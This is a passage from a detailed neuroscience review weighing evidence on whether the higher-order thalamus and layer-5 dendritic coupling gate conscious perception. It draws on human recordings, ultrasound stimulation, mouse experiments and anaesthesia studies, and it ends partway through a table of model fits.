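The most detailed recordings come from Zepeng Fang and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2025. Five patients had electrodes in their brains to treat severe chronic headaches. The electrodes recorded simultaneously from the prefrontal cortex and the intralaminar, medial and ventral nuclei of the thalamus, according to Neuroscience News' *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified*. The patients watched for a faint disc of vertical lines and, after a delay, moved their eyes to report whether they had seen it. The rule linking answers to eye movements varied, so the patients could not prepare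 a movement during the delay, and they made matching movements on seen and missed trials.

Activity in all the recorded thalamic nuclei differed between seen and missed discs, from as early as 200 milliseconds after the disc appeared. The difference was earlier and stronger in the intralaminar and medial nuclei than in the ventral nuclei or the prefrontal cortex. Slow rhythms of 2 to 8 Hz linked the thalamus to the prefrontal cortex, and statistically the influence ran from thalamus to cortex. Fang and colleagues concluded that the intralaminar and medial nuclei act as a gate for conscious perception. In their 2024 preprint, *Human intralaminar and medial thalamic nuclei transiently gate conscious perception*, they made the stronger claim that these nuclei, rather than the prefrontal cortex, play the "decisive" role.

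The recordings show that activity in the higher-order thalamus changes with perception within a fraction of a second, much faster than arousal is usually thought to change. They are weaker evidence that the thalamus acts as a gate, because they can show only that two signals are related and that one comes first. A third area could drive both signals and reach the thalamus slightly sooner.

The visual cortex is an obvious candidate, because the comparison was between the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* reports earlier recordings from the intralaminar thalamus of seven patients who looked for faint faces. Stockart and colleagues point out that the thalamic signal distinguishing seen from missed faces came after one scalp signal linked to awareness and before another. Many researchers attribute the earlier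 scalp signal to the visual cortex. A recurrent processing theorist could therefore say that experience had already begun in the visual cortex and that the thalamus then helped relay the information forward.

Fang and colleagues could tell from activity in the thalamus and the lateral prefrontal cortex whether a patient had seen the disc more accurately than they could tell its contrast, the rule in force, or the direction or speed of the eye movement. They take this as a sign that the activity concerns consciousness and not some other part of the task. It also suggests that the activity carries more information about whether something was seen than about what was seen. Since the target was always the same kind of disc, the experiment could not show whether the thalamus distinguishes one content from another. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness* reports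 that the researchers suggest the thalamus starts the process and the cortex elaborates the content, which largely agrees with cortical theories of consciousness.

The thalamic activity could also reflect reporting or attention rather than conscious perception. The changing rule separates seeing from preparing an eye movement, but patients still had to decide on each trial whether they had seen the disc, and the activity could reflect that decision. The study of faint faces had the same limitation, since it included tests without reports but recorded from the thalamus only during a task with them. The neuroscientist Liad Mudrik raises the problem of attention in Scientific American's *Scientists Identify a Brain Structure That Filters Consciousness*. Patients might have attended to some discs more than others, and the thalamic activity might have tracked that attention whether or not they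 consciously saw the disc.

The sample is small and unusual, since doctors choose the patients and the electrode sites for medical reasons. Recordings from other patients so far only partly agree. *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings* describes single cells in the thalamus and the nearby subthalamic nucleus of patients undergoing brain surgery. The patients tried to detect a weak vibration on the palm and answered aloud after a delay. Starting about 150 milliseconds after the vibration began, some cells fired differently depending on whether the patient felt it. A reviewer of the paper noted that most of these cells fired more when the patient missed the vibration. This counts against the simple idea that the thalamus boosts whatever becomes conscious, but it does not refute a thalamic gate, because a drop in firing can also carry a signal.

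*New study identifies gateway to conscious perception* (Young, 2025) reports that Fang's team also cites crows as evidence. Crows have a thalamus but no layered cortex, and there is evidence that they consciously perceive things. The argument is weak because the crow cells known to track what the bird reports seeing are in a forebrain region that works similarly to the prefrontal cortex, not in the thalamus.

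### Rhythms before the stimulus

Griffiths, Zaehle and colleagues (2022), in *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex precede human visual perception*, examined thalamic activity before a visual stimulus appeared. They recorded from six epilepsy patients. Doctors had aimed the patients' electrodes at the anterior nucleus, but some contacts had landed in the adjacent mediodorsal nucleus. An arrow flashed for 17 milliseconds, a mask covered it, and the patients said whether it had pointed left or right.

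Patients' accuracy varied with the point in the cycle of a 7 to 8 Hz thalamic rhythm at which the arrow appeared. This rhythm was already visible 300 to 600 milliseconds before the arrow. The prefrontal cortex showed a similar pattern, both in the patients and in 12 healthy people recorded from outside the head. In the patients, the prefrontal rhythm led the thalamic one, more clearly before correct answers. The thalamic rhythm statistically accounted for only part of the relation between the prefrontal rhythm and performance.

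In Fang's recordings, by contrast, the thalamus led the prefrontal cortex. The two findings are compatible because one concerns the period before the stimulus and the other the period after it, and either side of a loop can lead at different times. But activity that precedes an unpredictable arrow cannot contain the arrow's direction. It can only make the brain more or less ready for the arrow, so the pre-stimulus result fits the enabling view at least as well as the alternative.

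Griffiths and colleagues also measured correct choices and not awareness. The patients were right on 75.9 per cent of trials on average, and they had to guess when unsure. Suppose they either saw the arrow or guessed with an even chance of being right. If they saw it on a proportion *p* of trials, then

*p* + (1 − *p*)/2 = 0.759

which makes *p* about 0.52. They would have guessed correctly on another 24 per cent of trials, so nearly a third of the "hits" would have been luck. Some people can also answer correctly about things they say they did not see, which would widen the gap between the measure and experience. Nor is it certain that the effect belongs to the mediodorsal nucleus. The researchers found no reliable effect in the anterior nucleus, but a direct comparison of the two nuclei found no significant difference either.

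### Stimulating the thalamus

Stimulating the thalamus can show that it causes a change, but the best-known results concern the state of consciousness rather than its contents. In 2020, Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues electrically stimulated the central lateral nucleus, one of the intralaminar nuclei, in anaesthetised macaques. At about 50 pulses a second, the monkeys opened their eyes and moved, and their cortical activity became more like that of waking. The effect depended on the rate and faded after the stimulation stopped. The stimulation may have restored the coupling inside layer-5 neurons that anaesthesia removes. But a monkey that wakes up regains all its conscious contents at once, so the experiment cannot show that the nucleus influences any particular one. The same limitation applies to a thalamic rhythm of 20 to 45 Hz. According to Neuroscience News, this rhythm appears in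 people when they are awake or in dreaming sleep and disappears in other sleep.

Testing whether the thalamus shapes conscious contents requires people who are already awake, and preferably healthy. Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues (2025), in *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception*, propose using focused ultrasound, which can reach deep structures through the skull. Jang, Fotiadis and colleagues (2024), in *Thalamic Roles in Conscious Perception Revealed by Low-Intensity Focused Ultrasound Neuromodulation*, had already tried it on 60 healthy volunteers. The final version of their paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in November 2025 as *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception revealed by low-intensity focused ultrasound*.

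The volunteers saw faint pictures of faces, houses, other man-made objects and animals, mixed with scrambled, unrecognisable pictures. After each one they named a category and said whether they had had a meaningful visual experience. The researchers aimed the ultrasound beam at four regions of the left thalamus in turn, the upper front, lower front, upper back and lower back. The ultrasound was on for 70 per cent of each pulse cycle for half of the volunteers and 5 per cent for the other half. Researchers think the higher percentage tends to excite neurons and the lower one tends to inhibit them, though other experiments support this only as a loose trend. The shorter pulses were more intense, so the average intensity was the same for both groups.

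Their main measure was sensitivity, or *d*′, which separates seeing better from merely saying "yes" more often:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

A hit is a "yes" to a real picture and a false alarm is a "yes" to a scrambled one. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. Suppose someone recognises 55 per cent of real pictures, close to the average before stimulation, and says "yes" to 10 per cent of scrambled ones. Then *d*′ = 0.13 − (−1.28) = 1.41. If hits rise to 60 per cent and false alarms stay the same, *d*′ rises to 1.53. If false alarms also rise, to 12.4 per cent, *d*′ is still 1.41, because the person has only become more willing to say "yes".

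The longer pulses raised sensitivity only when the researchers aimed them at the lower front region, which includes intralaminar nuclei and is rich in matrix cells. In the 2024 version, the increase was small, about 0.3 standard deviations, and was larger in volunteers whose beam had landed closer to the target. The 2025 version adds that the increase varied with the mix of core and matrix cells in the stimulated region, as one would expect from dendritic integration theory.

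The targeting was less exact than the division into four regions implies. The beam was about 5 millimetres wide and 50 long, which is longer than the thalamus. Its centre missed the target by 8.3 millimetres on average, mostly in depth, and the skull and other tissue absorbed nearly 90 per cent of the energy. The ultrasound also made a sound, which 52 per cent of volunteers noticed with the longer pulses and 93 per cent with the shorter, more intense ones. No sham condition reproduced it. The sound was much the same wherever the beam pointed, so it can't easily explain differences between regions, but it is a more serious confound for effects common to all four.

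Even a real increase in sensitivity does not show that the thalamus shapes contents, since a more alert person would also do better at this task. A theorist of arousal would also expect to find the effect in the intralaminar nuclei. It is harder to explain by alertness why volunteers became worse at naming the category of real pictures with the longer pulses, since a more alert person should have done better. But Jang and colleagues attribute this drop to stimulation of any part of the thalamus, so it might come from the sound or from tissue elsewhere in the beam.

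A newer experiment makes the arousal explanation more plausible. In *Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers*, Hopkins, Cain and colleagues (2026) used ultrasound at settings meant to suppress activity. Each of 27 volunteers had three sessions: one targeting the central thalamus (the intralaminar nuclei and their surroundings), one targeting the pulvinar, and a sham. After central thalamus stimulation, volunteers were about 9 milliseconds slower to press a button when a signal appeared, and their odds of a lapse in attention were 64 per cent higher than in the sham session. In a separate task, they also missed more visual targets on both sides of the screen. If suppressing this region makes people drowsier and worse at detecting things, exciting it might do the opposite, which would be enough to explain Jang and colleagues' main result.

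Stimulating the pulvinar on one side did not reduce general alertness, but volunteers responded less to cues on the opposite side of the screen. The difference from central thalamus stimulation was statistically significant, but the difference from the sham session fell just short. This is the best human evidence that part of the higher-order thalamus affects responses to some stimuli and not others, though the effect is on spatial attention, and Hopkins and colleagues did not ask what the volunteers experienced.

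In *Electrophysiological Brain Connectivity and Subjective States Evoked by Electrical Stimulation*, Pantis, Togo and colleagues (2026) passed current through electrodes in or near the mediodorsal nucleus of 12 awake epilepsy patients and recorded what they reported experiencing. Eleven noticed a change, and most described bodily sensations or emotions, often unpleasant ones. Stimulating the thalamus can therefore add particular contents to the experience of someone who is already awake. But the thalamus may not produce those contents itself. The same sites were strongly connected to the insula and cingulate cortex, which process bodily feeling and emotion, so the current may have triggered the experiences there. At some sites, signals ran more strongly into the thalamus than out of it, which fits two-way communication better than the idea that the thalamus simply enables cortical activity.

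### Silencing part of the pathway in mice

Researchers can interfere with particular connections in mice in a way that no human experiment allows. They give layer-5 cells in one cortical area a light-sensitive protein, then shine light on the ends of those cells' axons in the thalamus. This blocks that area's signals to the higher-order nucleus while the cells keep firing. Koster and Mo review the results.

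Qi and colleagues (2022) silenced the input from the primary touch cortex to the posterior medial nucleus while mice used their whiskers to tell textures apart. The mice did much worse, especially with similar textures. They did about as badly when the researchers suppressed the whole nucleus. Silencing the nucleus's input from the motor cortex or from the whisker centre in the brainstem had little or no effect. If the nucleus merely supplied excitation, it is unclear why the mice would need its input from the touch cortex in particular.

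Mo and colleagues (2024) blocked the same input and filmed the activity of cells in the cortex. Their mice had learned that one texture brought a reward, and cells in both the primary and secondary touch cortex normally responded more to that texture. Blocking the input while the whiskers touched the surface left responses about as strong as before, but the preference in the secondary area switched to the other texture. In the primary area, equal numbers of cells preferred each texture. A general loss of excitability should weaken responses, and it is hard to see how it could reverse a preference without changing response strength. The larger change in the secondary area also fits the anatomy, since the nucleus drives that area and only modulates the primary one.

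McKinnon and colleagues (2025) used light to silence layer-5 input from the primary visual cortex to the pulvinar, and mice became worse at telling apart the angles of striped patterns. As a control, they showed the pattern in a part of the visual field whose cortical cells lacked the light-sensitive protein, and the light had no effect. A drop in alertness would have impaired the mice wherever the pattern appeared.

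These results make it very unlikely that the thalamus's only role in perception is to keep the cortex awake. They are weaker evidence about consciousness, because a mouse reports its choice by licking or moving, and a preference for a rewarded texture could reflect the texture's value or the choice of action rather than how the texture feels. Mo and colleagues' mice could still largely detect that something had touched their whiskers. Blocking the pathway did severely impair detection in an earlier study by Takahashi and colleagues (2020), but the drug they used acted through every stage of the task.

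Neske and Cardin (2025) provide the best mouse evidence for the other side, with results that are roughly what a cortical theorist would predict. They compared the signals a higher visual area receives from the pulvinar with those it receives directly from other visual areas. The direct cortical fibres carried mostly visual information, while the pulvinar's fibres carried more information about movement and arousal (inferred from pupil size). Silencing the direct input clearly reduced the area's responses to visual patterns, while silencing the thalamic input reduced them only moderately.

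Other groups have found more visual detail in the same pathway. Blot and colleagues (2021) and Han and Bonin (2024) reported that pulvinar fibres respond to the same kinds of pattern as the cells in the area they reach, and match them more closely than direct cortical fibres do. All three groups recorded fibre endings in layer 1, whereas the strong onward connections from the higher-order thalamus to higher cortical areas end mainly in the middle layers. They may have sampled too many modulatory fibres and missed some of the driving ones. The mice also only watched patterns and made no decisions. Neske and Cardin's result shows that a large part of the pulvinar's output concerns arousal, but it does not contradict McKinnon and colleagues' finding that mice need the pulvinar's cortical input to tell patterns apart.

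### The pathway nobody has isolated

The mouse studies show effects on one content and not another but have no reports of experience, and the human studies that include such reports show no clear effect of this kind. Even in mice, the results do not establish that the signal has to travel from one cortical area through the thalamus to the next. When researchers block the layer-5 endings in the thalamus, they also cut off input to relay cells that project to the striatum or the amygdala. When they silence fibres from the thalamus to the cortex, they also affect relay cells driven by the superior colliculus instead of layer 5.

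To isolate the transthalamic pathway, researchers would have to control only the relay cells that receive layer-5 input from one cortical area and project to another. Certain viruses can cross a synapse and mark the cells on the far side, which has worked for inputs to the thalamus from below the cortex. The method fails here because layer 6 of the same area also projects to the thalamus, so the virus marks relay cells that receive input from either layer. So far researchers have traced complete transthalamic pathways only in anatomical studies and shown them working only in brain slices. Experiments that silence only the direct fibres between two cortical areas are also rare, so nobody has fairly compared the two routes.

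Even a clean experiment of this kind might not show that the thalamus is part of the conscious process. The retina also determines which stimuli a person sees, and a cortical theorist can treat a transthalamic pathway the same way, as a late stage in delivering signals to the cortex. The theories make different predictions about what happens if the pathway falls silent after the signal has arrived. Experience should continue briefly if it is a process within the cortex, provided the cortex stays excitable, but should stop if it is the circulation of activity between thalamus and cortex.

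Mo and colleagues came closest to testing this when they silenced the pathway during the delay between the touch and the mouse's response. The mice got somewhat worse at telling the textures apart but could still do it. The loop might help maintain a percept, but the silencing might equally have disturbed the motor cortex or the striatum while the mouse was preparing its answer. The mouse may also have been remembering the texture during the delay rather than still feeling it.

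## Does coupling in layer-5 neurons track consciousness?

Dendritic integration theory makes predictions about single cells that researchers can test without isolating a whole transthalamic pathway. The apical dendrites of layer-5 neurons should influence their cell bodies whenever an animal is conscious, and only then. Which cells fire in bursts should also depend on what the animal perceives. Experiments with anaesthetics test the first prediction, about the state of consciousness, and experiments in which mice detect faint touches test the second, about its contents.

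### Anaesthesia disconnects the dendrite

The central experiment is still the one Suzuki and Larkum published in 2020. Apical dendrites receive input from many distant places, and an anaesthetic might silence any of them, so a quiet dendrite under anaesthesia would prove little about coupling. Suzuki and Larkum therefore stimulated the dendrites directly. They made the dendrites of mouse layer-5 cells light-sensitive, lit only the topmost branches with a tiny optical probe, and measured the electrical response at several depths down to the cell body. In awake mice, the activity travelled down the dendrite and the cell bodies fired rapidly. Under isoflurane, urethane or a mixture of ketamine and xylazine, the activity faded on the way down and the cell bodies fired few or no impulses.

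Under anaesthesia, signals failed to pass from the dendrite to the cell body. A lack of feedback from other areas cannot explain the neurons' silence, because the light replaced that feedback. The drugs had not disabled the cell bodies either. As Suzuki and Aru point out, many other studies show that sensory signals arriving near the cell body still make these neurons fire under anaesthesia. The three anaesthetics also differ chemically, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one drug.

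Blocking the metabotropic receptors for either acetylcholine or glutamate, the cortex's main excitatory transmitter, had the same effect as the drugs. Some of the glutamate receptors release calcium stored inside the cell, and Suzuki and Aru suggest that this calcium may control the coupling, though nobody has shown that it does.

Inactivating the posterior medial nucleus, a part of the thalamus, also disconnected the dendrites, so the coupling can fail without an anaesthetic. But the mice were awake, which means an animal can be awake while some of its layer-5 cells are decoupled. A defender of the theory can reply that this nucleus mainly serves touch, so the mice may have remained conscious and lost only the conscious feeling of touch. If that is right, coupling can fail in one part of the cortex and continue elsewhere, a possibility Bachmann and colleagues had left undecided. However,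 the experiment measured cells and not perception, so it cannot show whether the mice lost any feeling.

There is similar evidence from activity that arises naturally rather than being artificially triggered by light. Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022), in *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, filmed several types of cortical cell in mice. Under different anaesthetics, the spontaneous activity of layer-5 pyramidal neurons became synchronised over large distances, and no other cell type did this consistently. Suzuki and Aru add that activity in the apical dendrites became less synchronised with activity in their own cell bodies, and that both changes coincided with the loss and return of consciousness.

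Natural sleep partly matches anaesthesia. During sleep spindles, which are short bursts of rhythmic brain activity in non-REM sleep, the apical dendrites of layer-5 cells follow the rhythm but their cell bodies do not. Pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 do not show this difference. Suzuki and Aru conclude that anaesthesia and sleep probably share a cellular mechanism. But spindles take up only part of non-REM sleep, so these findings do not establish that layer-5 cells stay decoupled the whole time a sleeper is unconscious.

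### What else the drugs do

Anaesthetics change so much of the brain at once that decoupling might accompany unconsciousness without causing it. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, reviews 119 articles and describes changes at almost every level. Propofol makes relay cells in the mouse thalamus less responsive to their input. Isoflurane turns the thalamus's sustained response to a whisker movement into a brief one. It also weakens inhibitory transmission in the cortex, although anaesthetics are usually thought to strengthen inhibition. Anaesthetics also suppress calcium signals in astrocytes, which are non-neuronal cells.

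Anaesthetics also affect layer-5 neurons in ways other than decoupling. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* (2026) traces part of the action of a common anaesthetic gas to one potassium channel. This kind of effect makes the whole neuron harder to excite, whereas the theory concerns the link between the neuron's two ends. The finding doesn't contradict Suzuki and Larkum's, but it means that a drop in layer-5 firing under sevoflurane is not by itself evidence of decoupling.

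To show that decoupling causes unconsciousness, researchers would have to restore the coupling in an anaesthetised animal and see whether it woke up, or remove the coupling throughout the cortex of an awake one and see whether it lost consciousness. The closest experiments so far change more than the coupling. Suzuki and Aru cite one in which activating acetylcholine receptors in the medial prefrontal cortex made animals recover from anaesthesia sooner. The theory predicts this because layer-5 coupling needs those receptors, but activating them also affects many other cells.

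Ketamine is a harder problem for the theory. People whom ketamine has made completely unresponsive often report vivid experiences afterwards. Kordas contrasts them with people made similarly unresponsive by propofol or xenon, who did not report such experiences. Yet a ketamine mixture was one of the three anaesthetics that disconnected the dendrites in Suzuki and Larkum's mice. If ketamine also disconnects the dendrites in people during these experiences, consciousness does not require the coupling, and the theory in its clearest form is false.

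The evidence does not yet settle whether coupling tracks consciousness. Xylazine is itself a sedative and may have contributed to the loss of coupling in the mice. The dose also matters, since ketamine leaves cortical activity fairly complex at moderate depths of anaesthesia but makes it slower and simpler at greater depths. The mice may have had no experiences. Comparing several doses of ketamine alone would be informative, because the theory predicts that the dendrites will stay coupled at doses that leave people dreaming.

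The ketamine reports also show why an animal's lack of response is a poor sign of unconsciousness. Kordas describes studies in which researchers repeatedly woke people from sleep or sedation and asked what had been going through their minds. Several electrical measures that researchers had treated as signs of unconsciousness also depended on whether the person was in contact with the outside world, and none was specific to experience. The same could be true of apical coupling, but this method cannot test that in mice because they cannot report what they experienced.

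### Whisker touches that mice notice or miss

The evidence on the contents of consciousness comes mainly from two studies of mice that learned to lick when something moved a whisker. In *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception*, Takahashi, Oertner and colleagues (2016) varied the strength of the movement from unnoticeable to obvious while imaging calcium in the apical dendrites of layer-5 cells in the touch cortex. In some of the cells, the dendritic signal grew with the strength of the movement along much the same curve as the mice's detection rate. Near the threshold, where the mice noticed only some of the movements, the signal also predicted whether they would respond.

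That second finding matters more, because a signal that only grew with the stimulus might just reflect the whisker's movement. Here, dendritic activity differed with the mouse's response even when the stimulus was the same. Recordings from the cell bodies were consistent with this. According to *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness*, which models these experiments, bursts were associated with correct detections and with false alarms, when the mouse licked although nothing had touched it. They were not associated with misses or with trials on which the mouse correctly did not lick.

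When Takahashi and colleagues then suppressed the dendrites, the mice needed a stronger movement to respond. Activating the dendrites with light made the mice respond to weaker movements. So the dendritic activity affects detection and does not just accompany it. Activation also produced more false alarms. Aru and colleagues call it bold but "highly plausible" to interpret these false alarms as the mice feeling a touch that was not there.

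The false alarms could also have occurred just because the mice became more willing to lick. Thick-tufted cells send axons to movement centres, so activating them could encourage licking without producing any feeling.

The follow-up study makes this worry more pressing. The cells in the 2016 experiment could have projected to other cortical areas or to structures below the cortex. Takahashi, Ebner and colleagues (2020) tested the two types separately in *Active dendritic currents gate descending cortical outputs in perception*. Koster and Mo report that activating the dendrites of cells that project below the cortex increased detection, while activating those of cells that project within the cortex had no effect. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had guessed in 1994 that awareness might depend on large layer-5 cells that fire in bursts and project out of the cortex.

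Dendritic integration theory requires these layer-5 neurons because they drive the higher-order thalamus, but an explanation in terms of action also requires them because they drive the midbrain and brainstem. The result is a problem for theories that rely only on feedback between cortical areas, but it barely changes the case for either of the other two explanations.

Learning experiments lend some support to the explanation in terms of action. Koster and Mo report that as mice learned which touches brought a reward, the dendrites of the cells that project below the cortex responded more and more to the reward, while the other group's dendrites continued to respond stably to the sensation. If the first group's activity mirrored conscious touch, we would expect it to be steadier, since a touch on the whisker presumably feels much the same once it has become valuable. This isn't decisive,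 because a mouse may pay more attention to a touch that matters, but it is the opposite of what the theory at first seems to predict.

In the detection task in Mo and colleagues' 2024 paper, *A transthalamic pathway crucial for perception*, a panel touched the whiskers of mice, which then had to wait a second for a signal before they could lick in response. This delay helps to separate perception from action. When the researchers blocked only the branches that run from layer 5 of the primary touch cortex to the posterior medial nucleus of the thalamus, the mice needed a stronger touch to respond, but their rates of guessing and of lapses on easy trials did not change. So the thalamic branch contributes to detection, and the effect is not a general reluctance to lick. However, the researchers blocked the pathway in only four mice, which they compared with a few controls.

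Before running that experiment, Mo and colleagues had expected no effect, because earlier work had shown that mice can detect a whisker movement without the primary touch cortex. Suzuki and Aru mention that cats and rats without any cortex behave, with minor exceptions, like intact ones. Either these animals have experiences without layer-5 neurons, which would refute the theory, or they can respond to the world without experiencing it. In the second case, a lick shows only that the mouse detected the touch. Defenders of the theory need a reason to take a lick in the whisker task as proof of experience while dismissing the behaviour of animals without a cortex as unconscious, and so far the only reason comes from the theory itself.

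### A second way for the thalamus to help

In *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, Bast, Guest and colleagues (2025) found that the first-order thalamus also acts on the apical dendrite. They labelled fibres from the first-order nucleus for the whiskers in rats and mapped 13,296 contacts between these fibres and ten thick-tufted cells. About 60 per cent of the contacts were near the cell body, as expected. But the densest cluster was far up the apical dendrite, about 100 micrometres below its main fork, close to where calcium spikes begin.

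Before labelling the cells, they had recorded from 25 of this type, including these ten, while a puff of air moved the whiskers. When the cells responded, they fired a single impulse 89 per cent of the time, two impulses 8 per cent of the time and three impulses 3 per cent of the time. To find out why, Bast and colleagues built computer models of three of the cells inside a model of the surrounding cortex, varied everything they were unsure about, and kept the versions that reproduced the recordings, about a tenth of more than 660,000. In these versions they could remove one ingredient at a time:

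| What they removed from the model | Single impulses | Bursts of two | Bursts of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input that reaches the cell through other cortical cells | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Input directly from the thalamus | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| The dendrite's ability to produce calcium spikes | Kept | Kept | Lost |

The direct thalamic input is too weak to produce a calcium spike alone. It arrives about 2 milliseconds before the cell's first impulse and brings the dendrite closer to its threshold, so that input from other cells can trigger the spike. A dendrite that is already slightly excited before the whisker moves is more likely to reach the threshold. In the classic mechanism, an impulse from the cell body prepares the dendrite instead, but Bast and colleagues cite several studies in living animals in which these returning impulses had little effect on it. *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory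 Perception*, a review, reports a related timing problem. In one experiment it describes, feedback reached the touch cortex too long after the sensory signal for the two to coincide. Thalamic input might help where returning impulses have little effect, but it might not help much with late feedback, since its effect also fades quickly.

This finding partly supports dendritic integration theory, because it confirms that the thalamus can help an apical dendrite affect the cell body. But the input comes from a first-order nucleus, is fast, and works by adding a little excitation, whereas Suzuki and Larkum's gate depends on a higher-order nucleus and slow metabotropic receptors. The two mechanisms could well operate together, in which case neither nucleus has sole control of the coupling. The finding also makes the division between a basal end for evidence and an apical end for context less clear,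 because sensory signals go directly to both.

The rats were anaesthetised, so if their bursts of three impulses came from calcium spikes, as the models imply, anaesthesia had not disconnected every dendrite. Bast and colleagues took the electrical properties of their model cells from brain slices, which may make the models more excitable than the real cells. They also tested the mechanism in the same rats by activating the thalamic fibres with light, but only indirectly, because they could not record from the dendrites at the same time.

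The table also affects how researchers can look for coupling. Larkum suggested that a burst might mark a coupled cell, but almost three-quarters of the bursts that Bast and colleagues recorded had only two impulses, and those did not need a calcium spike. A burst of three impulses is therefore better evidence of coupling than a burst of two. *Burst control*, an earlier modelling study, likewise distinguishes two types of burst and recommends re-examining claims that link bursts to conscious perception.

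### Are the dendrites ever uncoupled in a waking mouse?

In *Widespread and Highly Correlated Somato-dendritic Activity in Cortical Layer 5 Neurons*, Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2019) imaged calcium in the cell bodies and upper apical dendrites of 157 layer-5 cells in the visual cortex of five awake mice. The cell body became active at some point in 156 of them, and in all 156 the dendrite did too. The study did not find the pattern one would expect if coupling selected the contents of consciousness. In that pattern, dendrites and cell bodies would act together only in the cells that represent what the animal perceives, and separately in many others.

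Typically, 82 per cent of a dendrite's events coincided with one at the cell body. The exceptions were small, and allowing for size makes the overlap almost complete. The median size of a paired event was 3.24, and that of an unpaired one 0.58 (in units of brightness multiplied by time), so the share of dendritic activity that coincided with activity at the cell body was roughly

(0.82 × 3.24) / (0.82 × 3.24 + 0.18 × 0.58) ≈ 0.96

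which is close to the researchers' own figure of about 97 per cent. Showing the mice films, or letting them run, made both ends of the cells more active but did not change the correlation between them. Francioni and colleagues reported similar results from the mouse visual cortex the same year, with one asymmetry: activity became less frequent from the cell body towards the tuft.

These results fit the theory's account of the state of consciousness, since a waking mouse should have its gates open. They fit its account of the contents only if the gates stay open throughout waking and the contents depend on which cells receive strong evidence and context. That version of the theory is coherent, but it gives the coupling a smaller role and makes bursts in general less special than they seem in slices, where researchers have to make the inputs coincide.

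The method may exaggerate how tightly the two ends are coupled. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues tested their calcium indicator in slices and found that single or slow impulses produced almost no signal, even at the cell body, while rapid bursts produced a signal at both ends. A cell that fired single impulses without its dendrite would therefore have looked inactive, and the events they detected were those most likely to involve both ends. The camera also took only about 15 pictures a second of each end, too few to distinguish simultaneous events from those a few milliseconds apart. The researchers accept that the two ends might communicate more flexibly over times too short for them to measure.

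The correlation also doesn't show which end of the neuron started the activity. In the slices, a spike in the dendrite made the cell body fire, but a rapid burst at the cell body also set off a spike in the dendrite. This helps to explain an older finding that would otherwise count against the theory, that calcium spikes in the dendrite usually coincide with bursts at the cell body in anaesthetised animals too. Suzuki and Larkum tested only the dendrite's effect on the cell body, and a drug could block that effect while leaving the reverse one intact. The theory therefore depends on whether the dendrite's effect on the cell body tracks consciousness, and imaging that shows both ends active at once cannot isolate that effect.

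Comparing the same cells in both states avoids some of these problems. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* reports such a comparison in the retrosplenial cortex of mice, an area involved in navigation. The researchers worked out how much dendritic activity normally accompanies a given amount of activity at the cell body in awake mice. Under anaesthesia, dendritic activity fell well below that level. Activating a class of inhibitory cells in layer 1 had a similar effect. This confirms that anaesthesia affects the apical end more than the cell body, but the likely reason is that the dendrites received less feedback or more inhibition. Anaesthesia may both reduce the input to the dendrites and weaken their influence on the cell body, and only an experiment that controls the input, as Suzuki and Larkum's did, can separate the two effects.

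### Longer dendrites in people

The most serious doubt about applying the theory to people comes from the laboratory behind the 2019 study. *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons* (2018) reports direct recordings from the dendrites of human layer-5 cells, in slices of living tissue from brain surgery. Input to the far end of a dendrite affected the cell body less in human cells than in rat cells, even when the dendrite produced a spike of its own. The human cells also fired fewer bursts.

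Defenders of the theory can answer that a slice has lost its thalamic input and most of its acetylcholine, which are supposed to hold the gate open. In a news item from ECN Berlin about related work on human cells in layers 2 and 3, Larkum says more generally that nobody knows how these dendrites behave while the whole brain is active. This is fair, but rat slices lack thalamic input and acetylcholine too, and their cells still burst readily. The difference between the species therefore needs another explanation, and the obvious one is that human cells are longer. Human coupling may need a stronger gate, or more input at once, or it may matter less than it does in rodents. So far, all the direct evidence that coupling tracks consciousness comes from animals that cannot report what they experience, and coupling looks weakest in the cells of humans, who can.

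### How to test the theory in people

Dykstra, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing circuit-level theories of consciousness in humans* that recent methods make human tests possible. A sensor outside the head picks up a response only when roughly 10,000 to 50,000 pyramidal cells receive input together, so it cannot show what happens inside a single cell. But the currents that produce these signals flow mainly along apical dendrites, and their direction depends on which end of the cells receives the input. Researchers can therefore use a model of the cortex to infer a signal's likely source.

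Fernandez Pujol and colleagues did this for a response called the auditory awareness negativity. Listeners tried to hear a regularly repeated tone among random ones. The auditory cortex produced an extra deflection, from about 100 to 300 milliseconds after each tone, only when they noticed the tone. Fernandez Pujol's team tried to reproduce the signals for noticed and missed tones in a simulated patch of cortex by changing the timing and strength of its inputs. For the missed tones, they used an input to the lower part of the cells at 48 milliseconds and one to the apical dendrites at 84. For the noticed tones, they only had to add a second apical input at 169 milliseconds. This made the simulated layer-5 cells fire in bursts, and most of the extra signal came from that layer.

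They compared this model with three others. The figures give the fit to the recorded signal, where 1 would be perfect:

| Model | Missed tones | Noticed tones |
|---|---|---|
| Late extra input to the apical dendrites | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Strong inhibition near the cell body | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| No early apical input; one late apical input for noticed tones | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| As above, with a second lower input | 0.08 | 0.89 |

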